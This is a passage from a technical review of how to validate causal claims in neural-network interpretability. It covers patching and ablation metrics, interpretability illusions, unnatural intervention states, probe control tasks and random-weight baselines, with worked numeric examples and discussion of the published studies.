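| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
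| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

The mean recovery is 200 per cent, almost entirely because of the least informative pair. Barez and colleagues note that values far above 1 and below 0 occur in practice, and they point to a newer version of the metric that stays between 0 and 1. Asiaee clips each ratio to that range, which brings the mean down to 67 per cent. But clipping can bias the mean upward. If a patch only adds noise, so that recovery is +40 per cent on half the pairs and −40 per cent on the other half, the true mean is 0 but the clipped mean is 20 per cent.

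Dividing the total gain by the total gap avoids both problems in these examples. It gives 6.5/12.1, or 54 per cent, for the three pairs in the table, and 0 for the noisy patch if its pairs all have equal gaps. Experimenters could instead leave out pairs with a tiny gap, but this changes D, so they should declare the cutoff in advance. Necessity and sufficiency are already ratios of means, and become unstable only when the model barely shows the behaviour on average.

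### Testing a whole explanation

A state can score highly on necessity and sufficiency without computing anything. *Causal Evidence*, an online guide to evaluating circuits, compares such a state to a wire. Cutting the wire stops the signal, even though the signal came from somewhere else. An experimenter also can't tell from these scores what the signal means. To test a hypothesis about what a state carries, the experimenter has to use the hypothesis to predict a particular new output.

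An interchange intervention does this by copying a state from a run on one input into a run on another. In the network described earlier that adds four numbers, state u is supposed to hold the sum of the first two and state v the sum of the last two. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, the output is 14. On a second input, 1, 1, 9, 9, u should hold 2. If the explanation is right, copying that u into the first run should change the output to 2 + 7 = 9. If u and v had the opposite roles, the copied u would be 18 and the output would be 18 + 7 = 25. The intervention can therefore distinguish these two explanations, which integrated gradients could not.

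Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. It fits the common form, with Y equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A match is very weak evidence when the explanation predicts no change in the output. If the second input had begun with 2, 5, for example, the explanation would have predicted that the output stays at 14, and a state with no effect would have passed. A study should therefore report the accuracy separately for swaps where the explanation predicts a changed output.

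A single swap cannot tell a component that computes a value from one that only transmits it. If the next layer merely copies u, the copy will pass every test that u passes. *Causal Evidence* concludes that this limit applies to interventions in general, but a series of swaps can narrow down where the addition happens. If the experimenter can swap the first number by itself at one layer, and a single state at the next layer carries only the sum, then the network adds the two numbers between those layers.

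So far each variable has had its own state, but this is rare in trained networks. Suppose a network has two variables, p and q, and stores p + q in one neuron and p − q in another. Swapping either neuron's value for its value in another run can change both variables. The neurons' sum is 2p and their difference is 2q, so an experimenter can change p alone by swapping the sum and keeping the difference fixed. For example, the neurons hold 4 and 2 when p = 3 and q = 1, and 7 and 3 when p = 5 and q = 2. Moving the sum of 10 from the second run into the first, while keeping the first run's difference of 2, gives 6 and 4, the values for p = 5 and q = 1.

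Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed later, looks for such directions automatically. The swap has the form

h_new = h_base + P(h_donor − h_base)

where h_base and h_donor are the activations in the two runs and P keeps only the part that lies along the chosen directions. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the outputs that the explanation predicts. The search optimises the same score that the study goes on to report, so the researcher needs to measure interchange accuracy on inputs that the search has not used. Even a good result on new inputs doesn't establish that the model normally uses the subspace, as the "interpretability illusion" mentioned earlier shows.

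Interchange interventions mostly test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests whether the output stays the same when the explanation implies it should. If u depends on the input only through the sum of the first two numbers, then on the input 3, 4, 5, 2 an experimenter can replace u with its value from any input whose first two numbers add up to 7, such as 1, 6, 8, 8, and the output should still be 14. In a full test, the experimenter makes such replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The test would refute the claim that u depends only on the first number, because taking u from 3, 9, 8, 8, which also starts with 3, changes the output to 19.

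Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to an explanation that includes too much. Someone who claims that u depends on all four numbers can replace u only with its value from an identical input, so the output never changes. Asiaee places causal scrubbing on the border between his two classes because a study can use it either to judge a reduced explanation's fidelity or to measure what selected components contribute.

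### When the tests disagree

The toy network mentioned earlier is an OR gate, which outputs 1 whenever h1 or h2 is 1. On the input (1, 1), removing either state leaves the output at 1, so each state has a necessity of 0. Each also has a sufficiency of 1, because either state alone keeps the output at 1. An experimenter who tested only sufficiency would conclude that each state is the whole mechanism. When the pair is treated as one state, its necessity and sufficiency are both 1.

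An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both states are 1, reverses the result. The scores also depend on the inputs. The table shows this for h1, where the ablated value is always 0.

| Network | Inputs | Necessity of h1 | Sufficiency of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | (1, 1) only | 0 | 1 |
| OR gate | All four combinations equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| AND gate | (1, 1) only | 1 | 0 |
| AND gate | All four combinations equally often | 1 | 0 |

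In the OR gate, h1 has some necessity when measured over all four input combinations, because the other route is inactive on the input (1, 0). An experimenter who suspects redundancy can therefore look for inputs that activate only one of the two routes.

GPT-2 Small behaves somewhat like an OR gate on the task with Mary and John. Asiaee restored only three name mover heads in corrupted runs and recovered, on average, 96.4 per cent of the clean logit difference, measured by his clipped ratio. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. The two experiments used different procedures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that these heads are nearly enough to produce the behaviour and barely necessary for it. Unlike in a true OR gate, the model's backup heads take over the copying only once the name movers are gone.

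The obvious remedy is to ablate states in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers have to choose which groups to try, and a group with a low necessity score may still have a backup in another group.

Redundancy is one reason Joshi and colleagues warn against inferring necessity from a successful patch. They treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that, for a single prompt, the output would have been different if S had been set to 0. Barez and colleagues' score is an average over prompts, which belongs one level lower on Pearl's ladder, with interventions.

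Part of this dispute is about words. Joshi and colleagues call an intervention on S "sufficient" if it shifts the model's average output. By that definition, an ablation that cuts a metric from 4.0 to 1.0 is evidence of sufficiency, but Barez and colleagues would report it as a necessity of 0.75.

An average can also hide what happens on individual prompts. A necessity of 0.5 could mean that every prompt loses half its score, or that half the prompts lose their entire score. Opposite effects can cancel out. If two prompts both score 4, and ablating S takes one down to 0 and the other up to 8, the mean is still 4 and necessity is 0, although the first prompt's score depended entirely on S.

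The runs behind the average contain this information. Elsewhere in their framework, Barez and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, behavioural coverage, which is the share of prompts on which ablating S changes the metric by at least some threshold. In the example with two prompts, coverage is 100 per cent for any threshold up to 4. Reporting coverage alongside necessity answers most of the objection. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both restoring and disrupting patches, but researchers normally average those results too.

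Even when necessity is judged prompt by prompt, the result depends on the metric. Suppose ablating S lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0 on every prompt. The right answer still scores higher, so S is not necessary on any prompt if "output" means the higher-scoring answer. If "output" means the exact scores, almost every state is necessary, because almost any ablation changes them slightly.

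### Sparse features and probes in a state-space model

Scores that apply to any state should let researchers compare techniques directly. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for Mamba-130M, a small state-space model. State-space models read text one token at a time, carry forward a fixed-size summary, and have no attention heads to examine. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find one circuit (here, a group of activation dimensions) and linear probes to find another. They copied each circuit's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and, in a separate test, set them to zero.

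| | Circuit from the autoencoder | Circuit from probes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Necessity | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Sufficiency | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The autoencoder appears to have found the better circuit, but the scores come without formulas, circuit sizes, a random circuit for comparison or a margin of error. Without a formula, readers can't tell whether 0.72 means the same as a necessity of 0.72 under Barez and colleagues' definition.

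The missing circuit sizes may be the most serious gap. Adding components to a circuit usually raises both necessity and sufficiency, and the whole network scores 1 on both if ablating everything reduces the metric to 0. The autoencoder's circuit scores 0.17 higher on necessity and 0.16 higher on sufficiency, but it might do so if it simply contained more dimensions. Mohan and colleagues compare their chosen states with random ones in their steering experiments, but not for these two circuits.

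The autoencoder was also unusual because it compressed 768 activations into 230 numbers, whereas most sparse autoencoders expand the activations into a much larger dictionary. Even if it did better in a well-controlled comparison, we would learn little about the features that other researchers study.

In a second set of results in the paper, Mohan and colleagues report that ablation raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 394.1 per cent for the autoencoder's circuits. For the probe circuits, they report that amplifying the activations raised the probability of a token by 218 per cent. These percentages can't be used to rank the techniques either, because both the intervention and the metric differ.

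A further problem with the first percentage is that it also appears in the main text, where it describes the effect of disturbing a set of states that the researchers chose in another way. It matches the result there for only one of nine kinds of fact, the network that first broadcast a programme, for which perplexity rose from 44.60 to 220.37. For the other eight, perplexity rose by between 46 and 475 per cent.

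Mohan and colleagues take the low sufficiency scores as a sign that Mamba's circuits work together and that none is enough alone. The circuits may instead be incomplete, or setting activations to zero may have damaged the model in ways unrelated to the task.

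## Could the intervention itself have produced the effect?

Every intervention has, to some degree, the same problem as zeroing Mamba's activations, because researchers want to know how a network works normally but can only observe how it responds to a change. That response can mislead them if the replacement value is unsuitable, the change activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, the intervention alters more or less than intended, or later layers compensate for it.

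### The replacement value

An experimenter who ablates a state has to put something in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the state's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value from another prompt.

Suppose a component adds 5 + s to the logit difference, where s is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. On a prompt where s is 1, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 6, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resampling from a prompt where s is −1 lowers it by 2. All three measurements are correct, but they differ because only zero ablation removes the constant 5, and resampling also inserts the other prompt's value of s.

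In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much such choices matter for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They varied the details of Wang and colleagues' test with averages, in which the circuit had scored 87 per cent. Most of the results are charted without printed values, but the directions are clear.

| Change to the test | Circuit's score |
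|---|---|
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the averages over more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant gap between using resampled values and using averages when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated connections. Some versions of the test gave scores below 0 or above 100 per cent. The version that ablates connections at specific token positions had a median well above 100 per cent, although they think it best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the whole model does, so something outside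 the circuit normally reduces that advantage.

Miller and colleagues compared zero ablation with resampling on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its true circuit was known. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling puts the same positions back, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation deletes them and the transformer fails. An earlier study had scored three circuit-finding algorithms, all of which used resampling, against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

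Resampling can also make a model look worse than random guessing. In another test, Pythia-2.8B had to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all its activations with averages gave a score of about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave a score of 0, because the model then named that athlete's sport.

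The choice of ablation therefore depends on the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for someone who takes that for granted. An experimenter can detect a problem by running at least two kinds of ablation. If zeros destroy the behaviour but averages and resampled values leave it intact, the state probably carries something that all the prompts share, or the zeros did the damage. Either way, this is poor evidence that the state distinguishes between the prompts.

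### Dormant pathways

Patching, like steering, can change the output through a direction the model never uses. Consider a layer with two units. The first, h1, is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but has no connection to the output. The output equals the second unit, h2, which is 0 on every input in the data. An experimenter copies part of the state (1, 0) from a donor run into a base run with state (−1, 0).

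| Part copied from the donor | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The donor and base differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along (1, 1)/√2 is (1, 1), and adding it to the base gives (0, 1). The value along this direction differs between the two runs because of h1, but changing it affects the output because of h2. The output changes as if the model read the concept from this direction, although it does not do so on any ordinary input.

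*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports a real case in GPT-2 Small. Each MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. These dimensions can act as h1. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in the layer-8 MLP that records which of the two names comes first. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model now prefers the wrong name.

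| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read eliminated most of the effect, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, where the researchers defined the disconnected part as what the name mover heads cannot read, all three patches worked about equally well. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is poor evidence about what the trained layer does.

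They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. This would also explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They also argue that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial, since the difference halves if the probabilities of two names move from 50.5 and 49.5 per cent to 50.25 and 49.75. However, the average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, which is far from a tie, and one of several components that contribute to the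 same behaviour can matter without changing many answers on its own. Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the search may have learned nothing general.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection uses a toy network from the original paper. On input x, its three units h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The unit h3 carries the signal, but its direction has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part and copy the rest from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect is left, so the direction fails the check even though everyone considers it genuine.

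This figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1 first, as they say the original code does, gives an output of 5, and the genuine direction passes. (They predict in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.) But the illusory direction, which combines h1 and h2, then passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h3. The check therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network. It works in the two-unit example and seems to work in GPT-2's MLP, where the state as a whole has no useful effect.

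Both sides accept the geometry but disagree about how to describe it. One can say that the MLP takes no part in the task, or that it contains two signals that cancel on ordinary inputs but not when a patch separates them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* acknowledges that rotating the toy network's units makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. Its argument assumes that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, and also relies on exact cancellation being improbable in so many layers.

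### Unnatural states

In the toy network with three units, patching h3 from input 5 into input 1 gives the state (1, 0, 5). No real input produces this state, because h1 and h3 are always equal on real inputs. The mismatch doesn't affect the output, since h1 never reaches it. Patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), where the unnatural value of h2 supplies most of the output.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these two kinds of departure harmless and pernicious. Departures are hard to avoid. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that repeated swaps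 of this kind eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured departures in published set-ups for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, and in all three the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Whether a departure from the model's normal internal states is harmful depends on the claim. Researchers need to know which pathway the change took if they claim to have found the model's own mechanism, but not if they claim only that adding a direction makes the model refuse. A departure that seems harmless on the tested prompts can also change the output in other contexts, and nobody can test them all.

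Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful kind with a layer of three units whose total activity decides between classes A and B. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two class-B states, and both become class A. In one, the only active unit is the third, which no natural input activates. In the other, the first unit is active at 0.25, exactly as on one of the natural class-A inputs. An experimenter who checked only the class could not tell these two results apart. Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch works only by activating an unnatural unit, but in their example this is true of only one of the two states.

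Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural states does not reliably identify cases where the intervention itself produced the effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could be activated by an intervention. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", patched states that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

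Optimising the intervention made the problem worse. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways of the three more visible kinds. Those pathways accounted for more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on the "he" or "she" task, and in 0.2 to 76 per cent of its successes on a task about singular and plural verbs.

Their own test looks at later layers:

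1. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its activity in natural runs that give the same answer as the intervention.
2. Repeat the intervention while holding these neurons within their ranges.
3. Measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears.

The test's score is how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. This high score is partly by design, because the test then suppresses the planted activity. In a harder version, every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. An improved test, which first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones, scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases but stayed near chance in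 others.

In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This suggests that standard interventions rarely rely on the more visible kind of hidden pathway on these tasks. It isn't evidence about unusual combinations, because the same measure caught at most 2.6 per cent of those when Liu and Chen had planted them. When they barred the search from using the most prominent directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes on the verb task relied on out-of-range activity, though nobody knows whether these involve a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

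Researchers can also try to prevent unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps each patched state close to the average natural state with the intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen found that the bad cases often lie close to natural states, so the penalty may not prevent them.

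Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in later layers. Without the penalty, at least 98.5 per cent of the search's successes in GPT-2 Small came mainly through visible planted pathways. With it, under 5 per cent did, and the search still succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. When they barred the search from using the genuine directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathways.

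### Incomplete edits and side effects

An experimenter who edits "singular" to "plural" in a model's activations may leave some of the old value behind or change something else as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems. Completeness is how fully the edit changes its target, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

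reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it falls closer to the lower of the two. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its low completeness makes its reliability low. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45.

Canby and colleagues obtain these numbers by training separate validation probes on data they did not use to design the edit. Their test case is BERT filling in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edit targets the grammatical number of "boy" and should leave that of "keys" unchanged. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after an edit from singular to plural, completeness is 0.8. If the edit was supposed to *remove* the information, the ideal probability is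 0.5, and the same reading gives a completeness of 0.4.

Completeness traded off against selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove a property, including the one in the original amnesic probing study, were far less reliable than methods that change it to another value. This is another reason to distrust the size of an effect measured by amnesic probing.

Validation probes, like all probes, show only what can be read from the activations. Some of the edits adjust activations until a probe's output changes, which might also change the validation probe's output without changing anything the model uses. Canby and colleagues found that the more reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour, which is some evidence against this possibility.

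Removing a property from a single layer is also not enough, because probes can often still recover it from later layers, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. Stronger edits may remove more of the property, but they may also do more collateral damage, and then nobody can tell whether the removal or the damage changed the model's behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so using the reconstruction can change the model's output even if no feature is edited. Suppose a metric is 4.0 in the normal run, 3.0 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and 2.5 when one feature is also removed from the reconstruction. Comparing the last run with the normal one gives the feature an effect of 1.5, but 1.0 of this comes from the reconstruction error. Experimenters can correct for the error by using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline,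 or by adding the error back after the edit. The two methods may still give different estimates, since later layers can respond differently to the feature when the error is missing.

### Later layers that compensate

An intervention can make a state the model doesn't normally use look important by activating a pathway that is otherwise dormant. It can also make an important state look unused if other components compensate for the change. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for example, backup heads compensated when the name mover heads were ablated, which made the name movers look less important than they were.

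Suppose an attention head directly adds 3.0 to the logit difference. When an experimenter ablates it, a later head adds 2.5 more than usual, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. The experimenter can detect this compensation by repeating the ablation with all later components held at their values from the normal run. The logit difference then falls by 3.0, and the gap between the two results is the amount of compensation. The drop of 3.0 measures the head's direct contribution in a normal run, while the drop of 0.5 measures how much the output depends on the head once later components can compensate.

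A drawback of holding later components fixed is that it combines an ablated head with later activity that the model computed while the head was intact. It also blocks any influence the head normally has through those components. If the head works mainly by passing information to later heads, the logit difference may barely change in the frozen run even if the head is important. Later layers may also compensate when the experimenter confines neurons to their normal ranges, which complicates Liu and Chen's test.

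### The minimum checks

These checks apply to heads, neurons, directions and autoencoder features, and most take only a few extra runs. A warning sign is a reason to test further, but it doesn't refute a claim by itself. There may also be a hidden pathway made of unusual combinations even if every check comes back clean, since none of Liu and Chen's tests detected such pathways on every task.

| Check | Warning sign |
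|---|---|
| Run the procedure without the edit: patch a state from the same prompt, insert an unedited reconstruction, or steer with strength 0 | The output already changes |
| Ablate the state with at least two kinds of replacement value | The verdict changes |
| If the state is part of a larger one, patch the larger state from the same donor | The part has an effect that the whole lacks |
| Compare later activations with natural runs that give the same answer, then hold them within their natural ranges | The effect disappears |
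| After the edit, measure the target property and at least one other property, at the edited layer and at a later one | The old value remains, or the other property changes |
| Repeat an ablation with later components held at their normal values | The effect becomes much larger |

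## How can chance and selection be ruled out?

A result can pass all of these checks and still be a fluke. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity. They had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, to show how easily this produces false discoveries. Joshi and colleagues cite the experiment because interpretability researchers run the same risk when they search thousands of features, directions or heads and report the best one. Researchers can guard against this by running the same procedure where there is nothing to find. They can also calculate how much of a score could be due to picking the best of many candidates, or to the particular prompts they sampled.

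### Control tasks for probes

A probe for parts of speech can do well by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, in roughly the same proportions as the real labels. Every occurrence of "dog" might then carry the label "preposition". They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and defined

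selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control works only because each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears. If every occurrence got a new random label, no probe could predict the labels on held-out text better than chance, and selectivity would just be accuracy above chance.

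Control accuracy also depends on the activations. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe with both the real and the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that prompts the language model for the label. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or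 models.

A good control task leaves available whatever shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

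Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This concerns only whether the property can be read from the activations, and the model may never use the state that a highly selective probe reads.

### Random components and random directions

A control for an intervention is to repeat it on random states that otherwise match the chosen one. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, these are random sets of 13 heads, preferably from the same layers, because heads in later layers affect the output more directly. For a steering direction, they are random directions of the same length, added at the same layer, because adding any vector of that length might disrupt the model.

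If r of N random states have at least as large an effect as the chosen one, the usual estimate of the probability of doing so well by chance is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + N)

If none of 99 random directions has as large an effect as the chosen one, p is 0.01. This calculation is valid only if the researcher didn't choose the direction for its effect on the same prompts.

Random directions can be too weak a baseline. Gemma-2-2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. If the activations vary mostly along a few directions, a random direction will largely miss them. A stricter baseline draws random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations and scales them to the same length.

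A random baseline can also expose a mistake in an experiment. In Asiaee's digit-recognition network, one pruning method kept 384 of the 512 neurons in a layer, and the pruned network agreed with the full one only 10.1 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Keeping 384 randomly chosen neurons gave 98.8 per cent agreement under the same interventions. A pruning method should not do this much worse than random selection, so the most likely explanation is an error in how the experiment built the pruned network or matched it to the original. Random selection also did about as well as a more elaborate method that merges neurons using learned maps, which reached 98.9 per cent.

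### Models with random weights

Researchers can also randomise the network itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
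- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and back
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token

They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature based on passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. If the descriptions reflect what a model learned in training, they should be much less accurate for the random models.

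For the largest model, descriptions of the trained version and the three random-weight versions were about equally accurate. Their score curves overlap in Heap and colleagues' charts, while the curve for the version that received noise stays near chance. Common measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations were also similar in many settings. In the smallest models, descriptions of the random-weight versions were less accurate than those of the trained model.

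A random network can still preserve information about its input. Many of its features respond to a single word, such as "tasks" or "small", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they remained tied to one or a few. This measure does separate trained from random models, and a study could report it alongside the accuracy of its descriptions.

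Heap and colleagues' experiment shows that accurate descriptions of features are not enough to establish that training produced them, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. The experiment provides little evidence about causal effects, because a random model predicts text so badly that it has no behaviour for a feature to support. Random weights are more useful for testing a search that optimises an intervention, like the one described earlier that found an even stronger direction in GPT-2's MLP after the researchers randomised its weights.

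### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder, which let them test causal effects too. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B. One baseline fixed each feature's direction at a random value and trained the rest of the autoencoder. Another used fixed random weights to determine what activates each feature. A third trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

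According to the paper's abstract, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test swaps features between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

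The match on causal editing comes from the third baseline, which is not really random. Each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. With fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for a fully trained autoencoder.

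The editing score makes that gap look smaller than it is, because it averages how often the target fact changes with how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would get 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for a score of about 0.5. The fixed random directions score 0.07 to 0.12 above that, and the trained ones 0.22 to 0.24 above it. So training does seem to improve causal editing substantially, but the random directions are still a useful baseline because they show how much of the score needs no learned directions.

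Selection explains some of the baselines' success. The editing test trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to swap, and the concept test picks the features that best separate two groups of examples. With fixed random directions, the single best feature predicted concepts with 70 per cent accuracy at one setting, matching the best feature in the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance.

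They also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

### Would another sample give the same circuit?

A circuit that beats every random baseline may still change when researchers draw new prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Each component has an average importance over all of the task's prompts. Researchers estimate this average from a sample, then apply a rule, such as keeping every component above a threshold. The resulting circuit depends on the sample and the rule as well as the model,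 yet studies seldom report how stable it is.

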